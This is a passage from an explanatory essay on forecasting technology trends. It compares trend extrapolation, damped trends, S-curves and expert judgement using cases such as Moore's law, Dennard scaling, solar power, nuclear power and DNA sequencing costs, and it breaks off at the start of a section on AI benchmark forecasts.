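The damped trend beat both the straight trend and no change every time. The straight trend beat no change in M3 and narrowly lost to it in M4. On M4's other measure, which compares each error with the typical year-to-year change in the same series, the straight trend beat no change by 11% on yearly data, and the damped trend again did best. The evidence for damping is therefore much stronger than the evidence for either extreme.

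The Theta method won M3, a contest among 24 methods. Hyndman and Billah showed in 2003 that it amounts to estimating the current level of a series and projecting it forward at half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data. In M4, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network did better still, with errors nearly 10% smaller than those of the main benchmark, which averages three simple methods.

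The later rounds are less relevant to long-term trends. In M5, held in 2020, competitors forecast Walmart's sales over the next 28 days, and the winner's errors were 22% smaller than those of the best benchmark. In M6, which ran from 2022 to 2023, competitors predicted which of five groups, ranked by return, each of 100 shares and funds would fall into. The benchmark was an ignorance prior that gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each group. Fewer than a quarter of the 163 teams beat it.

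### Conservative forecasting

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, conclude from results like these that forecasters should be conservative, meaning that a forecast should be consistent with everything known about the past and present. They derive 28 guidelines from this principle. Of the 105 papers they found with relevant experimental comparisons, 102 supported the guidelines. Ignoring a single guideline increased forecast errors by more than 40% on average.

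Under the guidelines on trends, forecasters should use the longest relevant record. They should damp a trend if the series is unstable, the recent direction conflicts with the longer one, there are reasons to expect opposing forces, or the forecast covers a longer period than the record.

This advice can favor forecasting continued change, because Armstrong, Green and Graefe call a forecast more conservative when it is more consistent with the past. If a cost has fallen by about 10% a year for forty years, a forecast that the fall will continue is more conservative than a forecast that it will stop tomorrow. The count of 102 papers out of 105 should be read with caution because the same three researchers wrote the guidelines and judged which papers supported them.

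### Do technologies behave like business series?

The M competitions are the best evidence on damping, but few of their series resemble technology costs, such as the cost of a transistor. A firm's sales can fall when a rival appears or customers lose interest. The knowledge that makes a product cheap is harder to lose, so technology costs are more likely to keep moving in one direction. On M4's yearly series, extrapolating a straight trend did about as well as forecasting no change, which suggests that past drift was a weak guide. By contrast, trend extrapolation has the advantage on about 50 of the 66 technologies that Farmer and Lafond collected, though the selection of published cost curves exaggerates this.

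The M3 and M4 competitions also tested shorter forecasts, only six years ahead for yearly series, while Farmer and Lafond tested up to 20. Over 20 years, a trend has more time to change, which favours damping, but damping a trend that continues also causes larger errors.

The standard form of Holt's method adds the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. A component whose cost has fallen from 100 to 60 in five years is losing 8 a year, so a straight line reaches zero after another seven and a half years. Damping may have done better in the M competitions partly because it prevents this kind of mistake, which a forecaster working with logarithms would not make.

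### How much of the trend to keep

Under Farmer and Lafond's model, the best fraction of the estimated trend to extend is a compromise between two errors. If the forecaster gives the estimate a weight of w, the expected squared error in the drift, with μ, K and m as before, is:

w²K²/m + (1 − w)²μ²

The first part comes from trusting a noisy estimate and the second from ignoring some of the real trend. Raising w increases the first and reduces the second, and the total is smallest when:

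w = μ²/(μ² + K²/m)

For solar modules, the best weight rises from 0.69 with five years of data to 0.94 with 33 years. Lafond and colleagues' longer record has a slightly stronger drift, which raises these weights to 0.76 and 0.95.

The best weight improves on the full trend most when data are scarce. With five years of data, it cuts the typical error of a ten-year solar forecast from a factor of 2.3 to 2.1. With 33 years of data, the two do almost equally well.

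The formula requires the true drift, which the forecaster is trying to estimate. The forecaster can instead use the typical size of drifts in similar technologies. If those drifts vary around zero with a standard deviation of s, the best weight has the same form, with s² in place of μ². Damping is then a compromise between the trend in a short record and an ignorance prior that treats a rise and a fall as equally likely.

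But a forecaster who knows something about similar technologies needn't centre that prior on zero. In Lafond and colleagues' data, a typical chemical became about 7% cheaper each year. Suppose the true drifts of chemicals vary around −0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.025, and a new chemical with a volatility of 0.07 has cost the same for five years. The forecaster should give the chemical's own record a weight of about 0.4, which makes the best estimate of its drift −0.04. Damping towards zero would instead forecast no change in cost. The true average is probably closer to zero than −0.07, since researchers mostly publish cost curves that fall.

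All of this assumes the drift stays constant, so the best weight is the same for a forecast one year ahead or twenty. Damped-trend methods also allow for a drift that fades. A common version multiplies the yearly change by a fixed fraction each year. With a fraction of 0.9, the first year's change is 90% of the trend, the second year's is 81%, and so on. A ten-year forecast then includes 5.9 years' worth of trend, and a twenty-year forecast includes 7.9. No forecast includes more than nine.

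The solar forecast from 2013 shows the risk of weakening a trend. The full trend predicted $0.25 per watt for 2025, in 2013 dollars, and a constant weight of 0.94 would have predicted $0.27. A trend that faded by a tenth each year would have predicted $0.43, about twice what bifacial modules cost.

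## When long trends bent or broke

A damped forecast assumes that a trend fades smoothly. Some real trends have kept their pace for decades, while others stopped within a few years or sped up. This section starts with the trend in computer chips, because engineers have forecast its end almost since it began and have recorded their reasons.

### Moore's law

In 1965, the most complex chips held 50 to 60 components, and the number had doubled every year since 1959. In his first forecast, Gordon Moore extended this trend by ten years and predicted about 64,000 components by 1975. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) judged that the forecast had held up well. His best example from 1975 was a charge-coupled device (CCD), an unusual kind of memory chip. An article from the Electrochemical Society points out that the largest memory in general use had less than half the predicted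 number of transistors, and puts the actual pace at one doubling every 17 months.

In his second forecast, in 1975, Moore predicted a slowdown. He split past growth into three sources: larger chips, finer features, and what he called cleverness, such as squeezing out unused space. Cleverness had accounted for about half of that growth, but the latest CCD memories had no unused space left, so Moore concluded that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years. He expected this around 1980 because he knew Intel was about to launch bigger CCD memories. Those products never reached the market because stray particles from the packaging corrupted their data, and the slowdown began immediately. His breakdown of causes gave him the right new rate, but he had the wrong date because he relied on inside knowledge of coming products.

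The trend has since slowed again. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, puts the doubling time of transistor density at more than three years. Annual growth has dropped from 100% to 41% to less than 26%. Extending the two-year doubling for a decade would predict a 32-fold increase, while a three-year doubling gives a tenfold one.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Growth in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, ended more abruptly. Clock speed rose by about 50% a year in the 1990s and stopped rising in 2007, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). The main reason was that faster clocks use more power. The US National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concludes that chips already used so much power that further increases made doubtful economic sense.

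Until then, chips had become faster without becoming hotter, because of a rule that the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974. Suppose every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of κ. The National Academies set out what follows:

- κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area.
- Each has 1/κ of the capacitance, which is the charge it stores per volt.
- The clock runs κ times as fast.
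- The supply voltage falls to 1/κ of its old value.

Power per unit of chip area is proportional to the product of transistor density, capacitance, frequency and the square of the voltage. When transistor dimensions shrink by a factor of κ, these change by κ², 1/κ, κ and 1/κ². The changes multiply to 1, so the heat per unit of area stays the same. If the voltage stops falling, the last factor becomes 1 and the heat per unit of area grows by κ². Since κ is about 1.4 per chip generation, each generation would then produce about twice as much heat per unit of area as the last.

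The Shape of Code identifies two limits that ended Dennard scaling. Engineers struggled to reduce the voltage below one volt, and the insulating layer in each transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. This kind of failure was foreseeable from physics, and Dennard's 1974 paper had warned that one form of leakage would not shrink with the transistor. But the physics wasn't enough to predict the date, which depended on how long engineers could work around the problem.

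Some researchers did predict the slowdown before it happened. In 2000, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues forecast in *Clock Rate versus IPC* that clock speeds would soon grow by only 12% to 17% a year. Clock speeds had been rising partly because processors did less work in each cycle. In 1992 a cycle of an Intel processor lasted 53 basic switching steps, and by 2000 it lasted 15. A single addition takes at least 5.5, so there was little room to shorten the cycle further this way.

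A typical fast processor ran at about 1 GHz in 2000. Here are four forecasts for 2014, when fast desktop processors actually ran at about 4 GHz:

| Forecast made in 2000 | Speed in 2014 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 GHz |
| Agarwal and colleagues' growth rates | 5 to 9 GHz |
| The semiconductor industry's joint roadmap | 13.5 GHz |
| Past growth of 50% a year | 290 GHz |

Agarwal and colleagues came closest, although they focused on slow wiring rather than heat. Earlier editions of the industry's roadmap mentioned heat as one reason clock speeds could not keep doubling with each generation, but did not add a limit on a chip's total power until 2007, the year the growth stopped. The no-change forecast was too low by a factor of 4, while the trend was too high by a factor of about 70.

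### Limits that moved

Other forecasts of the end were wrong. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a pattern, a process called optical lithography, so the wavelength of the light limits how fine the features can be. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traces how experts in the late 1970s calculated this limit. They used a standard formula from optics:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

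The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the equipment and the light-sensitive coating. The experts assumed that k was 1, the aperture was 0.167 and the shortest usable wavelength was 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). These values put the smallest printable feature at 1.44 microns, and the experts expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

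The formula was correct, but two of its three inputs were not fixed by physics. The aperture of 0.167 came from a working rule that the image should stay in focus over a depth three times the size of the smallest feature, and larger lenses reduce that depth. Chipmakers learned to work with less depth, lens makers built apertures of 0.43, and better coatings cut k below 0.5 in the laboratory. With an aperture of 0.43, a k of 0.5 and the same wavelength, the formula gives 0.28 microns, a fifth of the supposed limit. Henderson adds that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians could have explained the change as the predictable exhaustion of optical lithography.

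By 1994 experts put the limit of optical lithography at about 0.2 microns. A year later Moore wrote that he saw no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18, while admitting that some people had said the same about one micron. SemiWiki reports that optical methods eventually reached about 0.014 microns, or 14 nanometres. Levinson (2002) wrote more cautiously in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap* that chips at 45 nanometres and below would need a new kind of lithography unless there was a significant invention. The invention was to put water between the lens and the chip to bend the light more sharply.

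Forecasts about transistors themselves were no more accurate. *Why Quantum Information Processing*, from 2003, extrapolated the number of impurity atoms in a transistor, found that it would reach one by about 2020, and concluded that Moore's law would make no sense after that. Density was still growing in 2022, though more slowly. A 2012 warning was closer. Scientific American's *Moore's Law* reported that even optimists, including Moore, expected possible trouble in about a decade.

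Physical limits can be useful for forecasting, though this is easy to miss because people remember the failed predictions of the end of Moore's law better than the correct ones. Moore in 1975 and Agarwal and colleagues in 2000 each identified a source of growth that was nearly used up and could measure how little remained. The lithography experts whose predictions failed had assumed that the lenses and working habits of their time were permanent.

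### Airspeed, nuclear power and DNA

The official airspeed record rose by about 7% a year from 1920 to 1931, and by less than 2% a year from then until 1939, when propeller planes had reached 469 mph. Jets took it to 606 mph in 1945. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) measures a much sharper change in 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph. The record had risen by an average of 16 mph a year before that flight, and it rose by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. Progress then nearly stopped. The SR-71, an American spy plane, set the present record of 2,193 mph in 1976. Extending the 1956–65 trend would have predicted a record of about 10,000 mph by 2026.

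Faster flight was physically possible. A crewed rocket plane reached 4,519 mph in 1967, outside the official record category, and an uncrewed aircraft reached 6,755 mph in 2004. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, thinks the record stopped rising because the last generation of engines reached its limit and there wasn't the economic will to develop the next. He thinks a smart engineer and a smart economist could have predicted this, but he doesn't name anyone who did.

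In the United States, the first commercial nuclear reactors became cheaper to build, but those begun from the late 1960s onwards cost several times as much. Costs rose because safety rules changed during construction, building took longer, and utilities seldom repeated a design, not because of any physical limit. South Korea, which did repeat its designs, reported falling costs. Someone who applied Wright's law in 1970 would have expected costs to fall with each new reactor, and could have done better only by foreseeing changes in regulation and management.

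The fall in DNA sequencing costs sped up after 2007 and later slowed. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and $7 million in late 2007, an average fall of 35% a year. Over the next four years the cost fell by an average of 82% a year, to about $7,700. It then fell by about 22% a year, to about $500 in 2022.

Trend extrapolation would have failed twice for the cost of sequencing a human genome. Extending the 2001–2007 trend to 2011 gives $1.3 million, about 170 times too high. Extending the 2007–2011 trend to 2022 gives a hundredth of a cent, which is far too low. The first change came when laboratories replaced the old method, which read DNA one fragment at a time in each channel, with machines that read millions of fragments at once. These machines had been on sale since 2005, so someone who followed their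 cost instead of the average cost at the large laboratories could have seen the change coming.

### How often trends jump

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, including ship size, bridge length, chess programs and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, to find out how common such breaks are. It measured each jump by how many years of progress it represented at the previous rate, and classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large. For example, if a record rises by 2 mph a year and then by 60 mph at once, the jump is worth 30 years and counts as moderate. AI Impacts called a jump robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

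*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were large, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. One was the atomic bomb. Chemical explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power over a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

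These large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of each trend, which implies about a 1% chance per decade. They accounted for 14% of all progress. Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends in which it expected jumps, and it calls its results a loose upper bound.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend the forecaster expected. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

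Changes in the rate of progress matter more for trend extrapolation than jumps do. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and that in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. The highest temperature at which a material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the link between jumps and new rates a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters who see a jump should expect faster progress afterwards.

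The study can't show how often trends stop, because the researchers looked only for jumps above the trend. Their data do include some long stalls. After the Egyptians built the Great Pyramid, nobody built anything more than 20% taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

The top speed of propeller planes followed something like an S-curve. By 2017 the fastest piston-engined plane had reached 532 mph, only 13% above the 1939 record. Fitting such a curve to a young trend can't show where the ceiling is, because the early data don't contain that information.

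The standard S-curve, the logistic, has a ceiling C, an early growth rate k and a midpoint M, which is the inflection point where it reaches half of C:

y = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − M)))

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1. Dropping the 1 leaves:

y ≈ C × e^(−kM) × e^(kt)

Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost an ordinary exponential. Early data can show its growth rate, k, and its starting level, C × e^(−kM), but can't separate the ceiling, C, from the midpoint, M. Raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the midpoint ln(10)/k years later gives almost exactly the same early curve.

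The table compares two curves that start at 1 and grow at a rate of 0.5, or about 65% a year. The first has a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint at 13.8 years. The second has a ceiling of 10,000 and a midpoint at 18.4 years.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| 10 | 129 | 146 | 148 |
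| 14 | 523 | 988 | 1,097 |
| 20 | 957 | 6,878 | 22,026 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 9,970 | 3.3 million |

After thirty years the two curves differ tenfold, but after eight they differ by less than 5%, which is too little to detect in noisy real data. The growth rate of a logistic curve is k(1 − y/C), so when the lower curve reaches 5% of its ceiling, after eight years, its growth rate has fallen by only 5%, from 0.5 to 0.475. If yearly changes have a volatility of 0.15, like those of solar modules, a forecaster would need 36 years of data to reduce the uncertainty in the estimated growth rate to the size of that slowdown.

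Defenders of S-curves are right that all growth ends, so an exponential must eventually be wrong. But an S-curve needs a ceiling, and if the data don't show one, the forecaster has to guess it and should explain the basis for the guess. The same difficulty arises in the dispute over AI time horizons.

Sometimes a trend's ceiling is known in advance. The share of households that own a refrigerator can't exceed 100%, for example, so S-curves suit the spread of products better than their cost or performance. Even then, Woo and Magee warn that estimating the curve reliably takes enough data from the whole process. They instead measured how long products took to go from 10% to 30% of households.

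Even when a trend has a known ceiling, it may be hard to predict when growth will slow. Moore calculated in 1995 that chip sales had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986 and, at their current growth rate, would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. Chips could not make up all of world output, so growth had to slow, and Moore doubted that the share would go much above 1%. In 2005 the share was only about 0.5%. The 100% limit meant that the trend would end before 2050, but growth slowed decades earlier.

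### One method or a series of methods

S-curves describe progress in a single method, such as propeller planes, better than progress toward a goal, such as flying fast. The top speeds of propeller planes levelled off in the 1930s, but the overall airspeed record more than quadrupled between 1939 and 1976 because jets took over. A forecaster who extends a trend across methods assumes that somebody will find a successor before the present method stops improving.

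Magee and colleagues support the longer view in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2016). They studied 28 fields of technology. In every one, a constant exponential rate explained more than 70% of the variation in the logarithm of performance. They concluded that Moore's law works better for data covering many designs, and that experience curves such as Wright's law may work better for a single design in a single factory.

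However, a good fit of this kind doesn't prove that the growth rate was constant. If the rate halves in the middle of the record, a straight line still explains 97% of the variation. But a ten-year forecast from the end of that record could be badly wrong, because it would use an average of the old and new rates.

*Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six long records of how well people could store, send and process information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. In all six, performance grew significantly faster than an exponential, so doubling times became shorter. The records span methods from mechanical calculators to transistors. Forecasts that extended past rates would therefore have been too low over the long run, although the later slowdown in transistor density growth shows that the acceleration need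 not continue.

On this evidence, progress across successive methods is less likely to stop than progress within a single method. Forecasters still can't assume a constant rate, because a new method can change the pace, as in DNA sequencing, and sometimes no successor arrives, as with airspeed and clock speed. The published records also probably make successors look more dependable than they are, because researchers are more likely to chart a long series for a goal that several methods have served in turn.

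A forecaster can reduce the surprise by tracking the rival method separately. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 mph, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. But planes couldn't yet cross the Atlantic, so they improved for years without affecting the record for the crossing. When they had the range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the ships. This jump would have looked like a sudden break after eighty years of gradual progress to someone who followed only the liners, but a forecaster who plotted the speed and range of planes could have predicted it.

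## Trends against expert judgement outside AI

Moore foresaw the slowdown of 1975 because he knew how chips were made, which suggests that a forecaster should ask specialists before extrapolating a trend. Researchers have tested this most directly on energy technologies, because specialists have been forecasting their costs for years and many of the target dates have passed.

### The same costs, forecast both ways

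In an expert elicitation, specialists give a best estimate of some quantity and a range around it. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, collected 25 sets of elicitations from 2007 to 2016, along with records of actual costs. For six energy technologies, they could compare the experts' forecasts for 2019 with those of four statistical models, which were versions of Moore's law and Wright's law. All the forecasts were made at most ten years ahead.

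The models' 90% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' middle estimates were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. Both methods were too pessimistic, with middle estimates above the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

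Wide ranges explain part of the models' success, as they did for Gott's theatre forecasts, but they can't explain why the middle estimates were closer. The small sample is a bigger concern. All six technologies belong to one sector, where the same policies and market changes pushed costs down, so they are closer to one observation than to six. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models usually beat experts.

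Expert judgement and trend extrapolation can both underestimate how far costs will fall, as wind power shows. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* finds that most wind experts surveyed in 2015 did not expect costs to fall as much as they had by 2019–20. But the cost of onshore wind was then falling by 35% to 46% with each doubling of production, two to four times the long-term rate, so extending the long-term trend would also have been too pessimistic.

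Experts may also have a social reason to be cautious. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs at Imperial College London, told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) uses the statistical approach to forecast the cost of the whole energy system. It finds that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars, even without counting the climate damage avoided. The forecasts rely on Wright's law, so the case for moving quickly would be weaker if costs fell only with time.

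Way and colleagues support their method with tests on more than 50 technologies, but these are largely the hindcasts described earlier, which left out most of the technologies that failed to improve. The data since 2022 can't yet add much evidence. Solar has a drift of −0.10 and volatility of 0.15, so the trend lowers the logarithm of its cost by 0.30 over three years, while yearly shocks add up to a standard deviation of 0.26. Solar costs could therefore have stayed flat until 2025 without casting much doubt on the trend.

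### Solar power in the *World Energy Outlook*

The main scenario in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook* long showed the world adding about the same amount of solar capacity every year, which is a no-change forecast of yearly additions. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised its starting point each year to match what had been built, then drew another nearly flat line from there.

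In early 2016 the agency projected additions of about 50 gigawatts a year, according to Pulse Ghana. The table compares that figure with a trend fitted to the previous five yearly changes, the window Farmer and Lafond used for costs. Additions had grown from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 50 in 2015, or 24% a year. The last column gives rounded industry counts.

| Year | Flat projection (gigawatts added) | Five-year trend | Actual |
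|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50 | 62 | 75 |
| 2018 | 50 | 96 | 100 |
| 2020 | 50 | 147 | 140 |
| 2022 | 50 | 226 | 240 |
| 2024 | 50 | 349 | 600 |

By 2024, the flat projection was too low by a factor of 12 and the trend was too low by a factor of 1.7. The International Energy Agency had become more pessimistic about growth by 2018, when its outlook showed yearly solar additions declining to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

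The agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main scenario in those years showed where policies governments had already adopted or announced would lead, so it could not include subsidies that nobody had yet proposed. This defence is fair for the later years in the table but weaker for 2016, because most of the policies that affected that year were already in place when it began.

The reply also doesn't cover the agency's separate short-term reports, which the agency does call forecasts. In 2021 it raised its growth forecast for wind and solar by another 25%, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*. By 2022 its forecast for renewables was 76% higher than two years earlier, according to the same site's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. Some of that increase followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which could not have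 been predicted from the trend in solar installations.

### Births and reactors

Until 2002, the United Nations' main projections similarly assumed that fertility, the number of children the average woman would have at current birth rates, would level off in most developing countries near 2.1, about the rate that keeps a population stable in the long run. In many of those countries it kept falling. The UN's 2019 projections put South Korea's rate at about 1.1 in the early 2020s, but it was 0.72 in 2023.

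Whether extrapolating the trend would have done better depends on when the forecaster started. South Korea's fertility rate fell from 1.19 in 2013 to 0.98 in 2018, and extending that fall gives 0.80 for 2023, much closer than the UN's figure. But the rate barely moved between 2010 and 2015, so a forecaster who applied the same five-year rule in 2015 would have predicted about 1.26 for 2023 and missed the fall.

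The UN has also erred in the other direction. In 2012 it raised its projection of world population in 2100 from 10.1 billion to 10.9 billion, largely because fertility in several African countries was higher than it had estimated.

Nuclear power is the clearest failure of trend extrapolation among these cases. World nuclear capacity grew from about 133 gigawatts in 1980 to 246 in 1985, or 13% a year. Extending that growth gives about 1,560 gigawatts in 2000, but actual capacity was about 350. The extrapolation was too high by a factor of 4.5, while a forecast of no change after 1985 would have been too low by a factor of 1.4.

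Experts were also too optimistic about nuclear power. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener suspected that in the 1980s and 1990s power companies would build many fast-breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. Only a few were built. Gambhir (2021) notes that forecasters overestimated how far nuclear costs would fall.

In 1985 a forecaster could have seen that nuclear growth would not last. American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, and the plants still being connected to the grid had been ordered years earlier. Nuclear construction costs were also rising, whereas solar costs were falling in 2015. Both growth trends looked healthy on a chart, so forecasters needed to look at orders and costs to tell them apart.

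### Scoring old predictions

Some researchers have scored whole lists of old predictions, which avoids choosing one case at a time. Kahn and Wiener's book *The Year 2000* named a hundred innovations as very likely by the end of the twentieth century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), eight judges rated each prediction on a five-point scale. About 45% received an average rating of "good" or better, which counted as accurate. Business use of computers was among the best predictions, and human hibernation was among the worst.

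Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he allows that the wording leaves some room for doubt.

About 80% of the predictions on computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than 50%. Albright attributes the difference to the steady gains in capability and falls in cost that were already visible in computing in 1967.

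Later studies used a stricter definition of success, based on dates. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts covering up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

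Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts named the most events that eventually happened. Numerical trends again did best in a larger follow-up that checked 1,055 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. The forecasts came from 16 documents and covered population, the economy and the environment as well as technology. The table leaves out two methods with eight or fewer forecasts each.

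| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 16% |

Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method beats guessing, but the figures don't support that conclusion for experts. The statistical test checked only whether a method did significantly worse than guessing, so passing it is not evidence of doing better.

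Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that long-range forecasts were no less accurate than short-range ones. Forecasts succeeded 34% of the time at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond that. The 30% rule makes it easier for long-range forecasts to succeed, since a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule, so the difference in results probably comes from the choice of forecasts. Nearly a third of those Mullins checked were about population, which changes slowly.

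*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest score, an average of 76%. Kott and Perconti extracted 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit where it partly did. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information scored 87%, and those about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, scored 65%.

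Kott and Perconti's 76% and Fye and colleagues' 14% measure different things. Kott and Perconti counted a technology if any advanced country had tested a finished system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally, by 2020. A technology that arrived fifteen years early was therefore a full success, though it would have failed under the 30% rule. Kott and Perconti also treated statements that something was possible as predictions that it would happen, and they did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed. These choices matter for policy because Kott and Perconti (2025) use the 76% figure in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* to argue that long-term forecasts can guide NATO's research.

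### Were the trend questions easier?

Differences in accuracy between trend and expert forecasts probably come at least in part from the questions each is used to answer. Trend forecasts need a series of past measurements, so they cover things that have already been defined and counted. Experts often get the remaining questions. Mullins's trend forecasts include UN figures for urban and rural populations. Almost all of the expert forecasts come from one 1964 report, whose predictions included "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites this as a forecast too vague to judge, since it could mean one universal vaccine or several common ones.

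The comparison between methods depends partly on a few documents. One NASA report supplied 28 of the quantitative trend forecasts and 19 of their 38 successes. Without it, the success rate for quantitative trends drops from 48% to 37%, about the same as for models. That is still far above the experts' 16%, but the 16% depends on the 1964 report.

Albright's results, and those of Kott and Perconti, suggest that a forecast's accuracy depends at least as much on its subject as on its method. Kahn and Wiener did not make their computing predictions simply by extending trend lines, yet those predictions were much better than their others. Experts and trend lines both tend to do well when a field improves steadily.

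Separating the two effects requires a baseline, a simple forecast of the same events made at the same time. Open Philanthropy found that past forecasting exercises almost never have one, and that forecasters can look impressive just by choosing easy questions. It commissioned Mullins's study but warned against drawing major conclusions from it.

One small study does allow a comparison with chance. Kott and Perconti describe 18 scenarios for mental health care, written in 1981. Forecasters expected half of them to happen and half not to, and thirty years later 13 of the 18 forecasts were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something, though not necessarily more than a simple trend would have shown.

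Meng and colleagues compared expert and model forecasts of the same costs for the same year, so neither had easier questions. This makes their study better evidence that trends can beat experts than any of the larger studies that scored forecasts, even though it covers only six technologies.

### Why the famous cases favour trends

Solar power and South Korea's birth rate are well-known forecasting examples because official projections missed so badly. Choosing cases for that reason will make almost any rival method look good. Suppose that experts and trend lines are equally accurate, with independent, normally distributed errors. If we look only at cases where the experts missed by more than two standard deviations, the trend will have been closer more than 95% of the time. In reality the errors are not independent, since the same surprise often affects both forecasts, but the selection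 still favours the trend.

Including the IEA's other projections gives a fairer picture of its record. A study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that the projections were largely accurate on total energy demand but greatly underestimated the growth of renewables, especially solar. The accurate projections get less attention. Comparing the agency with a default would require scoring its projections of every quantity in an outlook against both a trend and a no-change forecast.

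Such a test would still leave some choices to the forecaster. The trend in the solar table works because it extends percentage growth in yearly additions. A straight line through the additions of 17 gigawatts in 2010 and 50 in 2015 gives about 109 gigawatts for 2024, less than a fifth of the actual figure. Someone who knew in 2015 that solar was growing, but not whether to extend the growth in gigawatts or in percentages, could have chosen either.

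New technologies have no cost record to extend, so forecasters have to rely partly on experts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex each component's design is and how much it has to be customised for each site. Experts can judge these features more reliably than future costs. The researchers then used the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast the cost would fall with production. When they tested the method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrating solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. Those three technologies have long records, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for a technology that nobody has built in quantity.

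## Forecasts of AI progress, scored

People have registered numerical forecasts of AI progress since 2021, and many of the outcomes were known within a year or two. Most of the forecasting questions are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing AI models. Forecasters typically predict the best score that any model will have reached by a certain date.

### A contest with no trend to extend

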